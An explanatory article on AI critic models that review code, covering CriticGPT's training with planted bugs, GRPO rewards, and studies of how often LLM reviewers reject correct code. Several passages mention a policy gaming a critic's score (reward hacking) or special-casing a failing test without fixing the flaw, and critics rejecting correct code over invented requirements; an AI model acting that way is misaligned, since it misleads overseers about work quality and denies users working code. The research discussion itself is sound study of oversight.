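# AI critic models as sources of natural-language feedback for code and agent policies

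## What an AI critic is and how its comments reach a code-writing model

An AI critic is a language model that reads another model's work and describes in words what is wrong with it. When the work is code, the comments resemble a colleague's code review, in that they quote a line, explain the fault in it and may suggest a change. Researchers call the model under review the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next output or action. An agent is a policy that works in many steps and uses tools, for example to read files, edit code and run tests. Many critics also give a verdict (pass or reject) or a score. A language model whose job is to give the verdict or score, with or without written reasons, is called a judge.

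The idea is fairly new. In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of natural-language feedback, reports that the literature has grown from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred.

### One bug, three kinds of feedback

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, illustrate the idea with a small task: write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. A short solution with a bug in it looks like this:

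```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The function compares characters, not directories. The path /safedir_old/keys.txt begins with "/safedir", so it passes the check and the function opens the file.

Suppose a test requests exactly that file and expects a refusal. The test fails with a message that no PermissionError occurred. This is execution feedback, which is what running the code reveals. It gives the policy clear evidence that its code misbehaves on this input, but doesn't explain why. The policy could add a special case for /safedir_old and pass the test without fixing the flaw. Someone also has to think of the test, since the function would pass a suite that only tried /etc/passwd.

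Suppose a judge reads the code and scores it 0.2 out of 1. The score ranks this attempt below one that scored 0.8, and training algorithms need that kind of comparison. But it gives the policy no information about whether the problem is security, style or a missing import.

In its comment on ChatGPT's answer to this task, CriticGPT identified the startswith() check as insecure, gave two ways around it (symbolic links, which redirect to another location, and directories with similar names), and recommended os.path.commonpath, which compares paths directory by directory, or a more robust method. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of feedback between a reward that carries a single bit per attempt and a full demonstration of the right answer, which is costly to collect.

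The critique comes with no proof that it is right, because nobody has run anything. In the function above, using commonpath would block /safedir_old, but a symbolic link inside /safedir that leads elsewhere would still get through, because neither abspath nor commonpath follows links. A policy that made only the suggested change would fix one of the two vulnerabilities.

### Five routes from critique to policy

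The ways a critique can affect a policy differ mainly in whether they change the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. If the weights don't change, the policy is as likely to write the same bug tomorrow as it was before the critique. Tayal and colleagues organise their survey around whether feedback has this kind of lasting effect, and *More Than a Score* (2026) makes the same distinction between feedback used while a model answers and feedback used to train it.

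The critique may go to a human rater instead of the policy. The rater reads the critic's comments alongside the code, discards the bad ones and gives a better-informed rating. The policy's weights change only when developers train on those ratings. Developers normally collect the ratings for this purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the policy to score well with that model.

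When a critique serves as advice during a task, the system adds it to the policy's prompt and the policy tries again, a loop known as critique and revision. The policy's weights don't change, and the advice is lost when the task ends unless the system stores it. Tayal and colleagues describe an agent that resolves a GitHub bug report by writing a patch, running the tests, reading the error messages, criticising its own patch and revising it. They also report that self-correction degrades when the critic has the same blind spots as the policy that wrote the code, which is one argument for using a separate critic.

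In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n solutions and the system keeps the one the critic rates highest. Again, no weights change. Selection uses only the rating, so the critic's written comments matter only if writing them makes the rating more accurate. Selection cannot help if all n solutions use startswith().

Developers can also train the policy on the revisions, so that it learns to write the corrected version on the first try. This changes the policy's weights, and the finished policy can work without the critic. Early projects discarded the critique and kept only the improved answer. Later ones kept the critique in the training example as context. That preserves more information, though Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to follow critiques without judging whether they are right.

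The last route turns the critic's verdict into a reward, a number that training tries to increase. This changes the code-writing model's weights but discards most of the critic's language. The survey arranges training methods along a "compression spectrum" from whole critiques to a single scalar, and the 0.2 above is at the scalar end.

These routes combine easily. The GitHub agent's successful and failed attempts, produced with advice and no training, can become training data a month later.

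### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given outputs. The developer supplies a task and a good answer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes several training methods as one update rule with different coefficients. For supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so every token in the example counts as good. The simplest way to train on revisions is to keep the ones that succeed and train the model to imitate them. Song and colleagues point out that the model then learns nothing from the failures, which are discarded.

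Reinforcement learning does not require a model answer. The policy writes its own attempts, a test suite or a judge scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less so. But good compared with what? The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network about as large as the policy to estimate a baseline. (Reinforcement-learning papers often call that network a "critic". It outputs numbers and writes no comments, so it is a different thing from an AI critic.)

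*DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces it, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Take four attempts at the /safedir task, with invented scores from a judge. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.23.

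| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks with startswith() | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.85 |
| Same check, clearer error message | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.43 |
| Same check, with a docstring | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.43 |
| Resolves links, then uses commonpath | 0.8 | +0.4 | +1.71 |

The algorithm makes the fourth attempt more likely and the other three less likely. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention for the standard deviation varies. Dividing by G − 1 when computing it would turn 1.71 into 1.48.) Because each attempt has a single reward, all its tokens receive the same advantage, so the import line of the fourth solution gets as much credit as the line that fixed the bug. The full method also limits how far each update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

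Each attempt's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. If a judge scored all four attempts 0.1 too low, the advantages would not change. Errors distort the advantages when they differ between attempts at the same problem, for instance if the judge gives higher scores to code with confident comments.

If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. For pass-or-fail rewards, Song and colleagues give the probability of this as p^N + (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success and N is the number of attempts. A policy that solves a problem one time in ten will learn nothing from about 66% of groups of four. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 16, which lowers the figure to about 19%. A critic that can tell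 a near miss from a hopeless attempt would give different scores to attempts that all fail the tests. I think that is a good part of its appeal as a source of reward, provided the scores reflect real differences between the attempts.

### Counting a critic's mistakes

Suppose a critic reviews ten programs, five of them correct and five with one bug each.

| Programs | What the critic reports | Verdict | Outcome |
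|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | No flaw | Pass | Right |
| 2 correct | One flaw that does not exist | Reject | False alarm |
| 3 buggy | The real flaw | Reject | Right |
| 1 buggy | One flaw that does not exist | Reject | Right verdict, wrong reason |
| 1 buggy | No flaw | Pass | False acceptance |

A critic raises a false alarm when it rejects correct work, as this one does for two of the five correct programs (40%). It makes a false acceptance when it passes incorrect work, as it does for one in five buggy programs (20%). Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, here three of five (60%). Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here three of six (50%).

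Judging this critic by its verdicts alone would overstate how good it is. It rejected four of the five buggy programs, but a policy that acted on its comment for one of them would change correct code and leave the bug in place.

A critic that rejects everything never accepts buggy code, so a fair test needs correct programs as well as buggy ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, built such a test from more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution. They call the rejection of correct code a "false negative", but someone who sees the critic as a bug detector would call it a false positive. This difference makes figures from different papers easy to misread.

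Outside the laboratory, nobody has a full list of the real flaws, so teams measure proxies. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), from the developers of a coding agent, defines a review bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that ended up in the merged code, and its recall as the share of all incorporated suggestions that came from the bot. These metrics measure what developers accepted, so a bug that both the bot and the human reviewers missed does not lower either number.

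### Why use a critic at all

The usual argument for using a critic is that checking can be easier than producing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which are slow to solve but trivial to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) adds factoring large numbers. If language models show the same asymmetry, a critic could catch mistakes that it could not have avoided if it had written the answer itself, and a weaker critic could supervise a stronger policy.

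The argument that checking is easier than writing is weaker for code than it first appears. Wei lists some data-processing programs among the tasks where checking takes as long as writing, because the checker has to follow someone else's code. He says code is quick to check when it has tests with ample coverage, but critics are most attractive where such tests are missing. Language models also aren't always better at verifying than at generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap on a set of factual questions and another in which models were better at generating. A critic's reliability at judging code by reading it therefore has to be measured case by case.

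The other argument, which seems stronger, is based on the limits of tests. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that self-contained programs with test cases are scarce even in collections of competition problems, and that it is hard to specify what a test should assert for open-ended tasks. Code that passes its tests can also still be poor. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The sample was small, with four reviewers and 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The result shows that the tests missed problems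 the maintainers noticed, but it does not establish that a critic would have noticed them too.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) argues that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what humans can review thoroughly.

A critic's comments don't help if the flaws are made up. Jin and Chen describe how a model can infer constraints that the task never contained, speculate about crashes without evidence, or treat a stylistic preference as a requirement. The harm from a hallucinated flaw depends on where the comment goes. A human rater can delete it after losing some time, but an agent in the middle of a task may "fix" working code, and a policy in training may learn the mistake.

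A policy trained to raise a critic's score may learn to write better code, or it may learn to produce whatever the critic scores highly, whether or not the code is better, which is a form of reward hacking. The score rises in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measure that the critic does not control, such as tests that played no part in the training. Guo and colleagues kept neural reward models out of their reasoning training because they had seen such reward hacking at scale.

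## CriticGPT: AI and human reviewers compared at finding bugs

OpenAI first tried critics as assistants to human raters on summaries rather than code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. They then asked paid raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

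The raters with help listed about 50% more flaws and were also harsher. They found fault with 78% of the summaries written by the model and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7. Unaided raters found fault with 54% and gave an average of 5.6.

Raters who see eight criticisms may accept some that are wrong, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better. As a check, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what the flaw was. Raters with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters working alone. The people who planted the flaws also reviewed the raters' criticisms and judged 71% valid from raters with help and 73% from raters without, so the criticisms in the longer lists were about as likely to be valid.

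A critic can only help with flaws it can put into words. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with a human judging how serious each criticism was. Choosing by the estimate gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The paper concludes that the models can detect some flaws that they can't or don't articulate.

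That conclusion is a bit stronger than the evidence supports. On simple addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the estimates. Saunders and colleagues also point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has a flaw without having noticed a particular one. McAleese and colleagues later trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, and found many cases where critics caught bugs that the classifiers missed. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

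### Planting bugs to train a critic

Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to check their results. McAleese and colleagues based CriticGPT's training data on planted flaws and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The process starts with a Python answer from ChatGPT. A contractor, one of the people OpenAI pays to rate ChatGPT's answers, edits the code to introduce a subtle bug. The paper illustrates this with a function that makes a list of n empty lists:

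```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After the contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The edited version of n_lists puts the same list in all n places, so adding an item to one adds it to all. A test that compares n_lists(3) with three empty lists passes for both the original and edited versions. The contractor writes an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in code review.

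The contractor also checks that the bug isn't too easy to find by running an existing critic on the code three times. If the critic catches the bug all three times, the contractor tries a trickier one. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the research team.

Next, the same contractor sees four critiques of the edited code side by side, three written by models and one that is the contractor's own explanation. The contractor scores each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it misses any other severe problem, and whether it contains a hallucinated flaw. Another score is for nitpicks, such as a complaint that the name n_lists is not very descriptive. The contractor also gives each critique an overall score relative to the others.

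A reward model then learns to predict the overall scores, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the comparison started from the same checkpoint, and CriticGPT received less fine-tuning compute, so any advantage it has is hard to attribute to a bigger model or longer training.

McAleese and colleagues collected ratings of critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code, but the contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. An unfamiliar claim about a library is hard to verify, and a contractor who hasn't noticed a bug can't penalise a critique for omitting it. Style also sways people's preferences. With a planted bug, the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted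 bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks, and they also agreed more often about overall quality.

Consistent ratings matter because the reward model has to learn a pattern from them. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4, not people, graded this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings produced a worse reward model.

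Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its precision became much higher but its recall fell, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

To recover some of that coverage, McAleese and colleagues added a search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs each time the trained critic reviews an answer.

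CriticGPT's critiques consist of quoted passages of code, each with a comment attached. The search constrains the critic's output so that it has to quote passages and comment on them, and it generates 28 samples for each answer under review. It then keeps the critique with the highest value of

score = reward model's rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

The bonus for each quoted passage sets how much the search favours long critiques. In an invented example, one critique quotes two passages and is rated 1.2, and another quotes five and is rated 0.9. With a bonus of 0.05, their scores are 1.30 and 1.15, so the search keeps the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2, the scores are 1.6 and 1.9, so it keeps the longer one.

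A bonus for length alone would favour padding. The reward model's rating counters this because contractors had marked critiques down for hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. Among critiques of equal length, the search keeps the one that the reward model predicts contractors would prefer.

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, matched to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length. Most of their results for CriticGPT use the 50th, which gives about four quoted passages per critique. By changing the bonus, developers can make the same critic more thorough or more cautious without retraining it. The search also made ordinary ChatGPT more comprehensive, but not highly precise.

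Nobody knows which setting is best for training a policy. Finding out would require collecting data and training separately for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

### What contractors preferred, and the two figures of 63%

For the evaluation, contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written each one, though they had a description of the known bug. Some programs contained planted bugs, while others contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had pointed out.

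On planted bugs the models won easily. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of them than the contractors did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The margins on natural bugs were smaller:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a contractor working alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
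| Contractor with CriticGPT over a contractor working alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

OpenAI's two accounts of the work appear to contradict each other because they give the same figure for different comparisons. In the paper's abstract, McAleese and colleagues write that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's web post announcing CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. The table shows that both figures are right, since the two rates happen to round to the same number.

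If CriticGPT beat the contractors and ChatGPT by the same margin, ordinary ChatGPT was probably about as good as the contractors on natural bugs, at least by this measure. 95% intervals for the three preferences would be about twice as wide as the intervals given here, but they would still lie above 50%.

The web post also opens with the claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure, 60.4% in the table, is how often another contractor preferred a critique written with CriticGPT's help to one written without it. It doesn't mean that people found 60% more bugs or rated answers more accurately.

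McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT run without its search step. They trained models of several sizes up to GPT-4's scale, plotted how often each missed a planted bug, and extended the line for ChatGPT until it reached CriticGPT's level. They call the estimate naive. It extrapolates well past the largest model they tested and applies only to planted bugs, which closely resemble CriticGPT's training data. On natural bugs, the same version of CriticGPT was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT, as described above.

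That last result arose partly because the production ChatGPT had received much more data and compute than the research models. When McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT under conditions closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version on natural bugs. This comparison is better evidence for the training method than the 30-fold estimate, since it involves no extrapolation and the bugs weren't planted.

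### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of them unrelated to code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

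The two groups of answers were probably not alike, so the fourfold difference may not mean that people became four times better at seeing flaws. The 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the description of the 6% includes no such filter. If CriticGPT is good at finding problems, the answers it flags are worse than average, and a second rater would have marked more of them down even without the critique. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect criticisms. A cleaner test would show the same flagged answers to two groups of raters, one with the critiques and one without, and then have experts check the downgrades.

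The result is still useful to a developer with limited money for second reviews, because a critic that picks out the answers worth rechecking saves time even if its comments don't persuade anyone. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing answers whose critiques scored well with the reward model raised the chance of catching a real problem and reduced the rate of hallucinated flaws.

### Hallucinated flaws, nitpicks and teams

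Contractors working alone made by far the fewest false or trivial complaints. Contractors using CriticGPT made more, CriticGPT alone made more still, and ordinary ChatGPT made the most. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's own rate as "still quite high".

CriticGPT's review of the /safedir function included a correct warning about startswith(), but it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading and ignoring "potential use-cases needing write or other file accesses". The task hadn't asked for write access. McAleese and colleagues present the sample as one where CriticGPT catches a real vulnerability but overstates other issues.

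In another sample, CriticGPT reviewed a human-written encryption function. It correctly warned that the code discarded the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. It also criticised the code's import of the pycryptodome library, stating that the preferred name is Cryptodome. However, the standard pycryptodome package installs as Crypto, the name the code had used.

Contractors who teamed with CriticGPT started with its comments already filled in. They mostly kept or deleted these comments, edited them less often, and rarely added new ones, so most of the team's comments came from CriticGPT.

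This explains how teams could do better than any setting of the critic alone. Suppose CriticGPT makes six comments, three real and three hallucinated. A lower length bonus might cut the list to two real comments and one hallucinated one, which raises precision from 50% to 67% but loses a real bug. A person who recognises two of the hallucinated comments and deletes them leaves three real ones and one false one. Precision rises to 75%, and recall doesn't fall. (The numbers are invented, but McAleese and colleagues found this pattern on natural bugs.)

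*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on AI assistance for human raters, interprets the results less favourably, saying that CriticGPT did better than individual people but could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance. This is correct for coverage, since teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, and the table above gives no sign that contractors preferred the teams' critiques. But teams made fewer false complaints, which matters a lot for training data. A rater who believes a hallucinated flaw marks down a good answer, and training then makes the policy less likely to write similar answers.

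Human reviewers filter the critic's claims best when they can check them. Almost any programmer could dismiss the complaint about write access, but judging the one about Cryptodome requires knowing that library. OpenAI acknowledges in its web post that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems.

Both sets of test programs contained known bugs, so the comparison doesn't measure how often CriticGPT would reject a correct program. Later studies measured these false alarms directly.

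### Did the critics really find more bugs than humans?

McAleese and colleagues write that models "catch more bugs than human contractors paid for code review". The strength of this result depends on the contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they declined only 4% of tasks. These were serious reviews, but McAleese and colleagues say it is "surely possible" to find people who would do better.

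The CriticGPT paper gives three reasons for the contractors' lower scores, in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the relevant library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The first reason has little to do with skill. The chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, so a reviewer who lists two problems is less likely to catch it than one who lists four. Contractors with a quota of comments to write might have caught more bugs, but they would also have written more nitpicks.

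CriticGPT also had an advantage on planted bugs because it had trained on bugs of the same kind. That can't fully explain its lead over the contractors, since ordinary ChatGPT beat them on planted bugs too. Contractors tried to keep only planted bugs that a critic had missed at least once, which worked against the models. A person had already caught every natural bug, which favored the contractors and may partly explain why they trailed by less on those bugs.

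The claim seems fair if "humans" means the people OpenAI employed for this work. They are the right comparison for reinforcement learning from human feedback, because their ratings shape the policy. The claim doesn't extend to an expert reviewing a codebase they know well. ChatGPT's answers in the training data averaged under 400 tokens, perhaps a few dozen lines. CriticGPT could not look at other files, and the study did not investigate complex bugs spread over many lines.

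In an experiment in the paper's appendix, however, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution to hard, contest-style programming problems. McAleese and colleagues paired solutions that passed the tests with ones that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. The critiques came from an early GPT-4-sized critic, which did not use the search step.

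According to the appendix, the failure occurred because the critic couldn't spot the bugs. It got only one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard. A stronger critic, or the same one with more attempts, might have done better. Still, this experiment measured whether contractors reached the right verdict, which is what they need to do in a training pipeline, whereas the headline results measured whether critiques mentioned bugs and whether people liked the critiques.

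### Does helping the raters improve the final policy?

CriticGPT was meant to help produce better policies, but the study didn't train any. McAleese and colleagues would have liked to have one group of contractors rate code with a critic's help and another rate it without, train a policy on each set of ratings, and compare the code that the two policies wrote. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings, and that better ratings lead to a better policy.

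They say the assumption could fail if critics introduce biases of their own. Contractors working alone make scattered mistakes, many of which cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a critic shown to every contractor can push all the ratings in the same direction. For example, CriticGPT criticised one encryption function for having no error handling around a routine text conversion. If it often complained like this and contractors often agreed, the policy would learn to wrap simple code in unnecessary error handling, and a count of bugs caught wouldn't reveal the problem.

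A published version of the missing comparison is hard to find, and the closest experiments each test one part of the chain. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators received different amounts of help, and a reward model was trained on each set of labels. The reward model's score rose by 3.2 points when annotators had access to search engines and frontier language models, but by only 1.1 points when they received just background information, such as the task category and guidelines. This supports the idea that help improves labels. But the annotators had several tools at once, so the effect of critiques alone is unknown, and the comparison doesn't extend beyond the reward model.

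*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) provides some evidence that better labels lead to better policies. It compares two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt used to generate their training labels. One set of labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%. The paper tentatively concludes that small improvements in labels may noticeably improve policies, but cautions that the experiment was limited. It also uses human preferences as the standard of quality, and agreement with unaided people can't measure how well critics help with flaws that people overlook.

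*RLTHF* (2025) compares final policies on conversation and summarisation. Policies trained mostly on AI-written labels, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% of the data, beat policies trained entirely on human labels. A mix of human and AI judgement can therefore produce a better policy than human judgement alone, but in this experiment people and models labelled different examples, and nobody used a critique to make a better decision.

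*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses no human rater. A weaker model criticises a stronger one, and the stronger model improves when trained on the results. This suggests that critiques can be useful training material, but it does not test the step where CriticGPT could go wrong, when a person has to decide whether to believe the critic.

Google DeepMind's plan for overseeing advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls critiques a natural way to help human raters and cites CriticGPT's success at catching bugs. It suggests that further AI assistance could criticise the critique. This leads to debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge. A second critic might have caught the mistake about Cryptodome, but it would also have given the rater more claims to check.

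When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to integrate similar models into its labelling pipeline, which would have been a good place to run the comparison. In 2025, while describing a newer code reviewer with access to whole repositories, OpenAI wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

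## Hallucinated flaws: how often AI reviewers reject correct code

CriticGPT's false-alarm rate is unknown, because every program in its evaluation had a bug. Jin and Chen measured false alarms for five other models by asking each to judge both the correct and the buggy solution to every task. The models rejected between 22.5% and 92% of the correct solutions, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

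### Matched programs and three prompts

The tasks are small Python functions from three public benchmarks. HumanEval already had a companion set of solutions with planted bugs. For MBPP, Jin and Chen made the buggy versions by joining a buggy fragment to the rest of the correct solution. QuixBugs contains classic algorithms, each in a buggy and a corrected version.

The models saw the task description and the code but couldn't run anything. Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

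In these HumanEval results, each cell gives the percentage of correct programs that the reviewer rejected, then the percentage of buggy programs that it accepted.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons | Verdict, reasons and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
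| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

False alarms far outnumber false acceptances, even with the plain prompt. When asked for reasons, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 93% of the buggy programs and 87% of the correct ones, so its verdict barely distinguished between them.

On MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, the rejection rates were even higher. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs. Some of these rejections may be fair. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution can reflect only one of several reasonable readings of a short description, so a judge that applies another reading is marked wrong.

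### Did asking for reasons make judgement worse?

On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the plain prompt and 451 with the repair prompt, while the number of buggy programs it passed fell from 19 to nearly zero. The repair prompt therefore produced about 14 extra false alarms for each extra buggy program it caught.

The other models didn't all follow this pattern. Asking Mistral for reasons lowered its false alarms on all three benchmarks, although on HumanEval it also passed more buggy code. Gemini barely changed. By contrast, asking for a repair raised false alarms above the plain prompt's level for every model on every benchmark in the main results.

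Even that finding is less certain than it looks, because Jin and Chen report a second, different set of figures for the repair prompt, which they use as the starting point for a remedy. In this set, Claude's false alarm rate on HumanEval is 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's is 25.0% instead of 34.1%, slightly below its rate with the plain prompt. If the same prompt can give results ten points apart, smaller differences between prompts mean little. The increases for GPT-4o and Llama are much too large to explain this way. Mistral's increase appears in both sets, but Gemini's appears only in the first.

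Both longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't inform the verdict. The experiment therefore tests whether a model judges differently when the prompt also requires a justification, not whether thinking before judging helps. The third prompt asks for a justification only if the answer is no, which may well suggest to the model that there is a flaw to find. Jin and Chen raise a similar possibility, that the wording changes the standard the model applies rather than the quality of its reasoning.

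Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, did try reasoning first. They asked eight older models to judge Java and Python functions with four prompts, including one that drew out step-by-step reasoning before the verdict and one that asked for no reasons at all. For GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, agreement with the test results was 0.21 on Java with the reasoning prompt and 0.16 without any reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap on Python was 0.10 against 0.05. So reasoning first helped a little, and the judge remained poor. (A single agreement score can also hide a shift from one kind of error to the other, which is the shift that Jin and Chen found.)

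### What the wrong verdicts were based on

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false alarms by the main complaint in each:

| Complaint about correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| A boundary is off, for example < where ≤ belongs | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a stated requirement, which the model has misread | 11.7% |
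| Everything else, including style and speed | 12.8% |

If the task is to return the items that two lists have in common, a judge might impose an unstated requirement by rejecting correct code for returning them in a different order. Rereading the task easily settles such complaints. The largest group of complaints is harder to settle because the model often declares the logic wrong without giving an input on which it fails. Jin and Chen suggest requiring judges to quote the requirement that the code violates and supply a concrete counterexample.

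Crupi and colleagues had people examine 15 false alarms and 15 false acceptances from each of their eight models. Hallucination was the most common cause of false alarms, at 33%. In these cases, the model criticised statements that did not appear in the function or reported a requirement as missing when the code met it. In another 19%, the model misinterpreted what a statement did. Some of these models were tiny by current standards, so the proportions may not hold for newer ones.

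In a further experiment, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had both accepted and rewrote each one without changing what it did, such as by turning a for loop into a while loop or renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Its judgements could therefore be shallow, since a model that understood what the functions compute would have accepted both versions.

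They also planted a small bug in each of the 332 functions, and both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. On the study's main set of functions, where the failures were mostly other models' mistakes, GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and 35% of the faulty Python ones. Planted bugs seem easier to catch than natural ones, so the low false-acceptance rates in the HumanEval table probably understate how often the judges accept code with natural bugs.

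In 37% of the manually inspected false acceptances, the judge missed wrong behaviour. In 32%, it lacked context, such as an object elsewhere in the project that a correct solution had to use. In 27%, the task description was ambiguous.

A model can also be right to reject code but explain the rejection badly. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the models' reasons for rejecting buggy code with the labels on the planted bugs. The reasons matched the symptom, such as "incorrect output", more than 90% of the time, but that is easy to do because nearly every bug makes the output incorrect. The reasons matched the type of bug between 38% and 75% of the time.

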